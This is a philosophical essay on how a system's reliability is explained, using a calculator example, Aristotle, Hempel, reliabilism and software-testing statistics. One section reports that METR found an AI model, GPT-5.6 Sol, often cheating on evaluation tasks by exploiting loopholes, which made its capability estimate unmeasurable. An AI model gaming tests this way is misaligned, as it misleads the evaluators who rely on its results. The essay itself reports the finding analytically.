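# Normative and Empirical Explanations of a System's Reliability

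## Two kinds of answer to why a system gets things right

A pocket calculator displays 408 when someone types in 24 × 17, and 408 is right. Anyone who asks why it is right can expect one of two answers. One is that this calculator has been right in every test people have run on it with numbers of this size. The other is that it adds 24 seventeen times, which is what multiplying by 17 is. (Most real calculators use quicker methods. This one is simple on purpose.)

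The appeal to tests is an *empirical generalisation*, which uses observed cases to state how often a system is correct within certain limits. The appeal to repeated addition is a *normative explanation*, which shows why what the system does meets the standard for a correct result. Philosophers use "normative" for whatever concerns what counts as right, as opposed to what merely happens. Both answers can be true of the same machine, and for most purposes a user needs only the tests. The difference matters most with systems whose workings few people can follow, and philosophers of science, knowledge and computing have all discussed it.

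### Three facts to explain

Someone who asks "Why is that right?" could want an explanation of any of three facts: that the system produced this output, that this output is correct, or that the system's outputs are generally correct. Philosophers call the fact to be explained the *explanandum*.

A broken calculator shows the difference between explaining why an output appeared, why it is correct, and why a system is generally correct. Suppose the display is stuck at 408 and someone types 24 × 17. The calculator shows 408 because the display is stuck. The answer is correct by coincidence, because the display stuck at the product of 24 and 17. There is no general correctness to explain, since the calculator is hardly ever right. Of the 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, it gets four right (24 × 17, 12 × 34 and the same two pairs reversed).

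Engineers who work on AI have had to draw a similar distinction between getting an answer right once and having a way of getting it right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) counts a correct answer that follows an invalid chain of reasoning as a reasoning failure.

An output is correct only relative to a *standard of correctness*, the condition it must meet to count as right. For the calculator, the output must be the product of the two inputs. This standard is not part of the machine, and somebody has to choose it. Marr (1982), whose book *Vision* shaped the study of perception as a kind of computation, illustrated this by asking why a supermarket cash register should add prices rather than multiply them. He answered by appealing to what shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying an item and then returning it should come to zero. The total should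 not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or if they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Marr claimed that these conditions define addition, so addition is the appropriate thing to compute.

Taken literally, Marr's four conditions do not quite single out addition. A rule that writes prices in binary and cancels matching digits satisfies all four, yet it would charge nothing for two loaves at the same price. Adding one more condition fixes this, for instance that a one-penny item always raises the bill by a penny. The argument keeps the same form, and it still involves no facts about wires or gears. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, reads this part of Marr's theory as a distinct explanation of why the function that the system computes suits the task.

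*Reliability* is then a system's tendency to give correct outputs, relative to a standard of correctness and to *operating limits*, the range of inputs and conditions that a reliability claim covers. The words "with numbers of this size" in the appeal to tests set such a limit. It matters because a calculator with an eight-digit display cannot show in full the product of any two five-digit numbers, however good its record with small ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* similarly says, in different terms, that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. How much evidence a claim needs is a separate statistical question.

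A different standard can change the verdict on a system even if the system stays the same. Under the standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a program behaves reliably when it detects a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a human reviewer. The same behaviour would be a failure under a standard that counted only finished answers.

### Aristotle on the fact and the reason

In *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on scientific knowledge, Aristotle distinguishes knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so (book I, chapter 13). His main example is the planets.

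Aristotle accepts this argument as a proof of its conclusion: whatever does not twinkle is near; the planets do not twinkle; so the planets are near. He says its general premise comes from induction or perception, so it rests on observation. But the planets' nearness is the reason they do not twinkle, so the explanation reverses the argument: whatever is near does not twinkle; the planets are near; so the planets do not twinkle. Here nearness, the term that links the premises, is the reason for the conclusion. Similarly, people infer that the moon is a sphere from the way it waxes, but it waxes that way because it is a sphere.

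A person who has only the proof of the fact still knows the fact and isn't guessing. In Mure's translation of Aristotle, which is perhaps the clearer wording in English, that person has "knowledge of the fact" but not of "the reasoned fact".

Like the steady light of the planets, the calculator's test record is evidence for a fact that it doesn't explain. The record gives us good reason to infer that 408 is right, but the calculator passed its tests because its answers were right, and they were right because of what it does with the numbers.

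Nearness is a physical condition that affects how a planet looks, whereas for whole numbers, repeated addition is multiplication, not a cause of it. This difference would not have troubled Aristotle, who also gave reasons that were not physical. He says, for example, that a high note harmonises with a low one because a numerical ratio holds between them.

Aristotle got the details of his astronomy wrong. In *On the Heavens* he explained twinkling by supposing that sight works by a ray, which is still strong when it reaches the nearby planets but quivers by the time it reaches the distant stars. Modern astronomers attribute twinkling to turbulence in the Earth's atmosphere. A planet appears as a tiny disc, and the flickering from different parts of the disc averages out, so its light looks steady. A star is so nearly a point that its flickering doesn't average out. Nearness therefore matters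 only because it makes a planet look bigger.

The rule that lights which do not twinkle are near outlasted Aristotle's explanation for it, which is a point in favour of rules based on observation. But someone who had only the rule could not have known where it would fail. It fails for the Andromeda galaxy, which looks like a dim smudge to the naked eye and does not twinkle, though it is about two and a half million light-years away.

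### How it works and why it is right

Knowing-why can be empirical as well as normative, so the contrast between knowing-that and knowing-why is not the same as the contrast between empirical and normative. A *mechanistic explanation*, for example, describes how a system's parts and their organisation produce its outputs, right or wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes it as a kind of causal explanation, one that reveals the inner workings between a cause and its effect. An engineer arrives at it by examining the machine, so it is empirical. It explains why 408 appeared, but does not by itself show that 408 is right.

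A second calculator, built to the same plan, might have a fault in its counter that makes it stop one addition early. It would then display 384 for 24 × 17. An engineer could trace how it produced 384 in as much detail as how the sound machine produced 408, but nothing in the trace shows that 384 is wrong. To call it a mistake, the engineer has to know, from outside the circuit, that the machine is meant to multiply and that multiplying by 17 takes seventeen additions.

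In a fragment on logic from 1897, the logician Frege made a related observation about brains. He wrote that it would be as absurd to call the dance of molecules in a brain true as to call an eddy in a river true. Both are processes, and processes are neither true nor false. Laws of nature determine how they go. On Frege's view, the laws of truth are more like the laws of morals or of the state, because they prescribe how people must judge if they are not to miss the truth. Frege was attacking the idea that psychology could supply the foundations of logic, but his point about brains extends easily to a calculator's circuits.

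The two contrasts therefore cross, and the calculator supplies an example for each combination.

| | Empirical | Normative |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowing that** | The calculator was right in every test so far. | 408 is the correct output for 24 × 17. |
| **Knowing why** | The adder and the counter, wired together in this way, put 408 on the display. | The calculator adds 24 seventeen times, which is what multiplying by 17 is. |

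Some of these entries are less pure than a table makes them look. "Right" in the test record is a normative word, and the testers needed the correct products from somewhere before they could mark the machine's answers. The record counts as empirical because observed cases are all that supports it. The normative explanation, for its part, has an empirical half, since somebody has to establish that this machine really does add 24 seventeen times. (That repeated addition gives the product for every pair of whole numbers is a matter for proof.)

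The mechanism also affects what a normative explanation must include. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, compares two multiplying machines. One uses the partial products that children learn at school, which for 24 × 17 means 24 × 7 = 168 and 24 × 10 = 240, then 168 + 240 = 408. The other uses successive addition. Both meet the same standard of correctness, but showing that the schoolbook machine meets it takes a different argument, which relies on splitting 17 into 10 and 7. The machines also differ in their timing, which the standard doesn't cover. The successive-addition machine takes about twice as long to compute 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*, because its time grows with the size of the multiplier. The schoolbook machine's time increases in steps, with the number of digits. A mechanistic explanation accounts for these side effects as readily as for the answers.

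Not everyone accepts such a clean split between mechanism and norm. de Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, examines Peter Kroes's claim that explanations linking an artefact's structure to its function are intrinsically normative. If Kroes is right, a full explanation of a calculator already includes the standard of correctness. This seems to be partly a question of where to draw the line. The standard is included once someone explains how the device works *as a multiplier*, rather than only why certain segments of the display lit up.

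The gap is easy to see in larger systems. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary mortgage applicant, Lucie. A bank turns her down because a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections. It explains that the network learned by matching the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and it lets her watch the calculation run from some 100,000 input numbers to the 550. She still does not understand why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness.

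The miscounting calculator suggests that the difficulty is not only that the network has too many numbers for anyone to hold in their head. The calculator's mechanism is small enough to take in at a glance, and it still does not settle what is correct. Lucie's question is slightly different. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the number *mean* anything about her credit, and a number has to mean something before it can be right or wrong. If the standard is agreement with the old assessors, the network could meet it perfectly and repeat every mistake they made.

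### Relying on a system and understanding it

The thesis at issue is that a generalisation about reliability can justify reliance on a system and still leave understanding unsatisfied.

The part about reliance is easier to accept. A shopkeeper who has checked a calculator against a few hundred sums done on paper has good reason to use it for the next sum of the same sort, however it works. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez et al., 2017) makes a similar point about automated decisions, that measures of overall performance may justify a system by showing its value, without explaining any given decision. It adds that if a version of a system that gives no explanations makes fewer errors overall, people might prefer just to monitor it, as long as the errors do not fall on protected groups or repeatedly on one person.

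The other half depends on what understanding is. *Understanding why* means grasping what a fact depends on, and people show it by saying what would change the fact. Someone who knows that the calculator works by repeated addition can say that a counter one short would turn 408 into 384. They can also predict a problem with 24 × 1.7, since 24 can't be added one and seven-tenths times. The shopkeeper, whose tests all used whole numbers, has no basis for either prediction. Further tests with decimals would reveal the failure but not the reason for it. Aristotle thought that inquiry generally follows this order. People first find that the moon is eclipsed, then ask why. Only an observer on the moon, who could see the earth blocking the light, would learn both at once.

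A sceptic can reply that this further wish is mere curiosity, and could support the reply with an example Cummins uses to show that prediction is not explanation. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and Cummins says Newton's explanation of the tides did not improve the predictions at all. That is too strong for modern tables, whose makers fit harbour records to periods taken from the motions of the moon and the sun. It seems fair for the older tables, which rested on harbour records alone. A captain with a good table had what he needed to bring a ship in, but he could not tell how dredging the channel would change the tide until someone took new measurements.

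## What a claim of reliability within stated limits says

A claim that a system is reliable has limits, even if no one states them, just as the captain's tide table was good only for one harbour dredged to one depth. The full claim has five terms: system *S* is correct by standard *C*, at rate *r*, on inputs from *D*, under conditions *E*. For example, the shopkeeper might claim that this calculator shows the product of the two numbers at least 99 times in 100, on the multiplications that come up in this shop, with a fresh battery and a careful user.

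### What each term does

Changing any one of the five terms makes a different claim, which can be false even though the original was true.

*D* covers how often each input occurs as well as which inputs can occur. The calculator stuck at 408 is hardly ever right if every pair of two-digit numbers is equally common, but it is always right in a shop that sells only boxes of 17 sweets at 24 pence a sweet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people who speak loosely of a program's reliability really mean its reliability in a particular environment. They add that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in actual use for the results to predict anything.

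The rate *r* needs a unit. Failures per hour suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous. Failures per demand suits the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when another system malfunctions. For flight control, where take-off and landing are the most dangerous phases, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. If every flight carries the same risk regardless of its length, doubling flight times halves the hourly rate.

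*S* changes with every repair or update, so the test record from before an update is, strictly, a record of another system. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes the same difficulty in medical programs that learn from data. A doctor may enter the same details for two patients who are alike in all relevant respects, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can also get different diagnoses for such patients on the same day.

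Two evaluations of AI models from 2026 show what happens when someone varies *E* or *C*.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had two scores on it on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

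The scores came from two harnesses, which are the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

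The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI had published a similar finding about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

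One could count the harness as part of the conditions, or say that ARC Prize tested two systems, each made of a model and a harness. Either description works as long as the claim includes the harness. Many reports left it out and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

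### One set of runs, three results

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting loopholes. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness, and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

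R&D World reported that METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted them as failures, which is its usual rule, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

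The 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures come from the same model and the same attempts, and differ only in *C*. The 71-hour figure comes from a change to *D*. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which made the estimate very uncertain. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so the 71-hour and 270-hour figures are far beyond the length of most tasks in the suite.

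METR can observe that a model used a loophole, but whether that counts as completing the task depends on what the task was for. For an employer who wants the work done, cheating is probably failure, and 11.3 hours is the right answer. A security team that wants to know what the model can achieve by any means might count it as success. The empirical claim therefore presupposes a standard of correctness, as the calculator's test record does. This is easy to miss with the calculator because nobody disputes what the product of two numbers is.

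### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If each trial has the same probability *p* of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the tester looks for the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

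A thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3% or higher, a tester would see no failures in a thousand trials at most about one time in twenty. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, which would also depend on how likely the tester thought the various rates were before the test. The shopkeeper who checked 300 sums and found no errors can claim an error rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the shopkeeper would need to check 3,000 sums and find no errors.

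The trials have to be independent and come from *D*. Typing 24 × 17 a thousand times into a calculator that always gives the same answer to the same problem counts as one trial.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the test. For an observer who starts with no view at all, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours is

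*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without failure. For a 95% chance, the period drops to about 53 hours.

### One failure in a billion hours

Bounds of this size are good enough for a shop. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement that a system on a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, though this formally excluded software faults. They do not think the requirement unreasonable, because it amounts to roughly a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

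By the 3/*n* rule, counting each hour as a trial, showing a rate that low takes about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy of such a system would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies the average wait drops to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

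One way to estimate a program's reliability is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli projected that trend, and those of five similar programs, down to the required failure rate. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach it would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and lowers the failure rate less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

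Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But the evidence is against independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

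Speeding up the tests works only for slow systems. If a system takes one input a day and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, the tester can reach Butler and Finelli's target in about 16 months. Flight-control systems already take about ten inputs a second or more, so testing them at that rate saves no time.

The developers' past record gives only limited support to a claim of reliability. Someone who starts with no view about a development method, and has seen it succeed in all of *n* projects, should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one in twelve chance of failing. A mathematical proof is a different kind of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the product.

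The argument is about what anyone can show before software goes into use, and it doesn't rule out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that record came from many switches in service.

The argument has held up fairly well. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. They also clarified that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, correcting a common misreading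 that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

They conceded that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the *test oracle*, the procedure that determines whether each output is right. If the oracle is wrong once in a million cases, a billion trials cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion. This problem differs from the one in METR's evaluation, where people disagreed about what should count as correct, because the oracle can misjudge outputs even when everyone agrees on that.

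Their reply also separates two kinds of evidence that safety standards tend to mix. A clean test run supports an upper bound on the failure rate, while proofs and good development practice support a probability that the program has no faults at all. People who know that a calculator multiplies by repeated addition have some evidence of the second kind, which the shopkeeper lacks.

### Which class of cases?

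Philosophers of knowledge also face the problem of choosing *D* when they discuss *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The process in her eyes and brain happened once, and only a *type* of process can have a success rate. Her process belongs to endlessly many types. These include forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. They also include classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, though here the obstruction is a pane of glass. The *generality problem* is to say which type's reliability determines whether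 her belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman require an answer to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and describe the types without assuming those verdicts. They call the prospects for such an answer "worse than bleak".

Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, had already tried to answer an earlier version of the problem. He argued that reliability is a disposition, like elasticity. A new thermometer can be reliable before anyone has used it, because its reliability depends on how it would perform in the sorts of situations people typically encounter. It can therefore be reliable even if it would give a wrong reading on the sun. Alston thought that psychological facts determine the relevant type. Forming a belief activates a particular mental function that turns certain features of the experience into a belief, and the relevant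 type consists of all the beliefs formed by that function.

Conee and Feldman reply that many functions operate at once. Smith's mind maps this exact leaf shape to "maple". It also maps a range of similar shapes to "maple", and a wider range of shapes to "maple", "oak" or "elm". Her one belief is an instance of all three functions, much as one pot boiling is an instance of water boiling at sea level, of water boiling and of liquid boiling.

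Choosing the narrowest function is worse, because it can count a baseless belief as justified. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who believes for no reason that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly that look, the narrow process is perfectly reliable, so his belief counts as justified.

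Alston's proposal looks more promising for machines than for minds, since engineers can often find out which procedure a machine follows. But the procedure alone does not determine how often the machine is right. A calculator with an eight-digit display follows the same procedure whether or not the answer fits, so how often it is right also depends on the problems it is given. Alston therefore still has to assess reliability over typical situations, and which situations are typical depends on the setting one considers.

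The philosopher Robert Brandom made this point with a well-known example about barns. A driver correctly identifies a real barn, but she could not tell a barn from a painted front. Nearly all the apparent barns in her county are fronts, so she is unreliable there. Nearly all those in the rest of the state are real, so she is reliable across the state. If the country as a whole is full of fronts, she is unreliable across the country. Her eyesight and the barn in front of her are the same in each case. Brandom concluded that objective probabilities give no stable answer to whether she knows it is a barn, because they depend on the *reference class*, the set of cases counted.

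Zalabardo (2017) disagrees, arguing in *Inferentialism and knowledge* that the problem does not undermine an account of knowledge as tracking the truth if tracking is defined by conditional probabilities. These are, roughly, how likely someone is to hold the belief if it is true and how likely if it is false. This may save the theory of knowledge, but it does not provide an overall success rate, which depends on the mixture of barns and fronts.

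A claim about a system's reliability depends on a reference class, but once someone has named the county or the country, how often the driver is right there is a matter of fact. The difficulty is in applying that rate to the next case, which belongs to many classes at once. In Hatherley's example, someone wants to know whether a doctor or a program is better at diagnosing a condition. The answer can differ between the whole population, the local community and the patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons.

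### When the inputs change

Even after people have agreed on a class, its contents can change. An overall rate is a weighted average:

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here each *w* is the share of inputs of some kind, and each *r* on the right is the system's rate for that kind. Suppose the eight-digit calculator is right exactly when the answer fits. If one sum in a thousand is too long, its rate is 99.9%. If the currency then collapses and prices gain so many zeros that one sum in five no longer fits, the rate falls to 80%, even though the calculator itself hasn't changed.

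In this case only the shares changed, so a shopkeeper who knew the rate for each kind of sum could work out the new overall rate without further tests. Hatherley's examples of *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data that developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use, often involve other changes. When wealthier people move into a hospital's neighbourhood, the shares change, but patients may also arrive with conditions missing from the original data, for which nobody has a rate. New record-keeping software may format the same information differently, so that a program misreads it. When a celebrity's diagnosis sends many more people to the doctor, the same symptoms may indicate the disease more or less often than before, which changes the rates for each kind of patient as well.

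Mechanical engineers can test a part under a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold under a lighter one. Software testers mostly can't do this because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. In 1993 they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is for a program, and so no way to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another.

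The usual remedy for dataset shift is to retrain the system on new data. But that changes *S*, and Hatherley warns that even a minor update can alter a system's behaviour dramatically. The hospital has to test again whether or not it updates the program, because its old test record covers patients it no longer has and, after an update, a program it no longer uses.

### What the claim licenses

Within its limits, a reliability claim supports predictions about how often errors will occur. A shopkeeper who does 30 sums a day with an error rate of at most 1% can expect no more than about two errors a week, but can't predict which sums will be wrong.

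Such a claim also supports comparisons, if the standard, inputs and conditions are the same on both sides. A comparison can justify using a system that is far from perfect. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

How far an error rate justifies relying on a system depends on how serious an error would be and how often the system runs. The shopkeeper's bound of 1% is fine for adding up bills. In a flight-control system that takes ten inputs a second, the same bound would allow an error every ten seconds on average.

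None of the three purposes requires an explanation of why the outputs are correct. Whether the rate alone is enough when the stakes are high is a separate question, as is why a system's limits lie where they do. But anyone who relies on the rate has to judge whether the next case falls within *D* and *E*, and a count of past successes does not settle that. When a customer first comes in with a foreign currency, the shopkeeper's 300 sums on paper are still all correct, but the shopkeeper has to decide whether the next sum is of the same sort.

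## Why a generalisation about reliability does not explain success

Suppose the foreign currency never turns up, and every sum in the shop is of the same sort as the 300 sums the shopkeeper checked. The shopkeeper can then rely on the next answer. But if a customer asks why 408 is right, "because this calculator is almost always right" is an odd reply, since the customer may already believe the answer and want to know what makes it right.

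One can put what is odd about the reply as an argument:

1. To explain a fact is to say what it depends on.
2. Anyone who says that *S* is usually right on inputs from *D* reports how often right answers occur in *D*, but not what their being right depends on.
3. So anyone who cites this generalisation to explain one right answer has only restated, for the whole class, the thing in question.
4. The generalisation is itself a fact, and it still needs an explanation.

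If anything, the dependence runs the other way, since the success rate depends on the individual answers, and 408 is one of them.

Step 4 is not a complaint by itself. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, since nobody could know every cause and condition behind a phenomenon. If a good explanation had to leave nothing unexplained, there would be no good explanations. The problem with this reply is that it leaves unexplained what the customer asked about.

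Both premises are open to dispute, and the best-known theory of explanation of the last century conflicts with premise 1.

### Explaining by law

On that theory, to explain something is to show that it follows from a law. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave the theory its classic form in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury level first drops a little because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, which leaves more room for the mercury. The level then rises fast because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. Hempel and Oppenheim divide this account into general laws, such as those about how glass and mercury expand, and particular facts, such as that the tube is made of glass. The drop and the rise follow logically from the laws and facts together.

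"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" sets four conditions for an explanation. The fact being explained must follow logically from it. It must contain general laws that the derivation requires. It must be testable, and it must be true. One can explain a law in the same way, by deriving it from wider laws. For instance, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth.

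None of the four conditions is about what a fact depends on, and a generalisation about a calculator seems to meet them:

- *Law:* Whenever someone multiplies two whole numbers on this calculator and the product has at most eight digits, the display shows the product.
- *Particular fact:* Someone typed 24 × 17, and the product has three digits.
- *Conclusion:* The display shows the product of 24 and 17.

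The conclusion follows, and anyone can test the premises, but the first line may not be a law. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes Hempel's later statement that laws are not just "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". A record of 300 sums is such a summary. Hempel also held that a law should not refer to particular things, and the first line refers to one calculator. So even on the theory most favourable to it, "this calculator has always been right" does not explain why 408 is right.

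The line is easy to repair, though, by making it about "every calculator built to this plan". That phrase refers to no particular machine and covers machines nobody has built yet. If the repaired line is a law, Hempel and Oppenheim have to accept the derivation as an explanation, and the first premise of the argument above is false.

### Laws as things to explain

Cummins, whose two multiplying machines came up earlier, thinks that explaining by law is a mistake from the start. His opening case is a formula that the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found in 1885 for some of the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

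λ = 3645.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

Here λ is in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. Setting *n* to 3 gives 6562, the wavelength of a red line, and setting it to 4 gives 4861, that of a blue-green one. The formula gives the correct wavelengths but does not explain them. Physicists had no explanation until 1913, when Niels Bohr derived the formula from a model of the hydrogen atom.

Defenders of explanation by law accept this and look for a test that separates formulas like Balmer's from laws that explain. Cummins reports wide agreement that nobody has found one, and he suspects none exists. He compares the whole approach to a joke in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, where examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a *dormitive virtue*, meaning a power to put people to sleep, and they applaud.

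Cummins finds the same problem in psychology. If a pigeon gets food whenever it pecks a key, it pecks more often. The Law of Effect covers this and similar cases, but Cummins doubts that it does more than restate them in general terms. Psychologists seem to agree with him in practice, since they call most of their laws *effects* and treat them as things to explain. In the McGurk effect, for example, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be making. Citing the McGurk effect does not explain why someone misheard a consonant in this way, because the effect is just the name for that kind of mishearing.

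Laws like these hold only for a special kind of system, because of how that system is made up and organised. Cummins calls them *laws in situ*. He thinks nobody would want a set of axioms about the liver, because people want to know how its parts produce what it does. The fundamental laws of motion, by contrast, hold for everything, so no special construction could account for them.

A calculator displays the products of numbers because of how someone built it. "Calculators built to this plan are right" therefore holds only of a special kind of system, which makes it a law in situ. On Cummins's view, such a law needs to be explained.

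Cummins goes too far when he suggests that no law explains in the way Hempel and Oppenheim had in mind. Their account of the thermometer explains why the mercury dropped before it rose. But a second derivation also seems to meet the four conditions: all thermometers of this type dip when plunged into hot water; this one was plunged into hot water; so it dipped. The reader learns nothing from this about why the mercury dropped. The original account explains the drop because it includes what the drop depended on, namely that the heat reached the glass before the mercury. So Hempel and Oppenheim's own example is rather good evidence for premise 1.

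### Expecting the right answer

A defender of success rates could reply that an explanation only has to remove surprise. Hempel and Oppenheim held a view close to this, that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict the event. By this standard, saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out is incomplete, since many cars with a blown tyre stay upright.

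Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) considered only laws without exceptions, and a success rate of 99% is not such a law. Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) added an inductive mode of explanation, in which the law and the facts make the event highly probable rather than certain. By that measure, a success rate of 99% explains a right answer very well, because it means a right answer is to be expected.

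Many facts give us reason to expect an event without explaining it. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but falling air pressure causes both, and the storm would come even if someone smashed every barometer.

Cummins adds the example of hammering a nail, which makes it hot. People knew this long before they could explain it. The accepted theory was once that heat is a fluid, called caloric, that spreads from hotter things to colder ones, so a cold hammer should not have warmed a nail. Scientists could measure and predict the effect without knowing why it happened. Later they came to think of heat as vibration, which made it obvious why hammering produces it. Their predictions about nails didn't improve, because those had always come from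 the measured regularity. Conversely, Cummins thinks we understand perfectly well why a falling leaf swirls, although nobody could predict its path.

Errors are another problem for this objection. Suppose a calculator gets one sum in a hundred wrong because a key sometimes sticks. The sticking key explains a wrong answer, even though a right answer was far more likely given the calculator's success rate. If an explanation had to show that its result was to be expected, there would be no good explanation for the wrong answer.

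### Crediting the device

Molière's doctor conveyed a little information when he said that opium has a power to cause sleep. Someone who takes opium at bedtime might have fallen asleep anyway, and his claim was that the opium caused the sleep, rather than the late hour or the warm bed. Similarly, when we call a calculator reliable, we credit the right answer to the calculator, whereas the one stuck at 408 was right by luck.

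This objection is partly right. When Siegel and Craver call the dormitive virtue a hollow explanation, they mean that it doesn't explain *how* a sleeping pill works. But if the question is whether the pill or the warm bath beforehand put someone to sleep, "it was the pill" is a useful answer.

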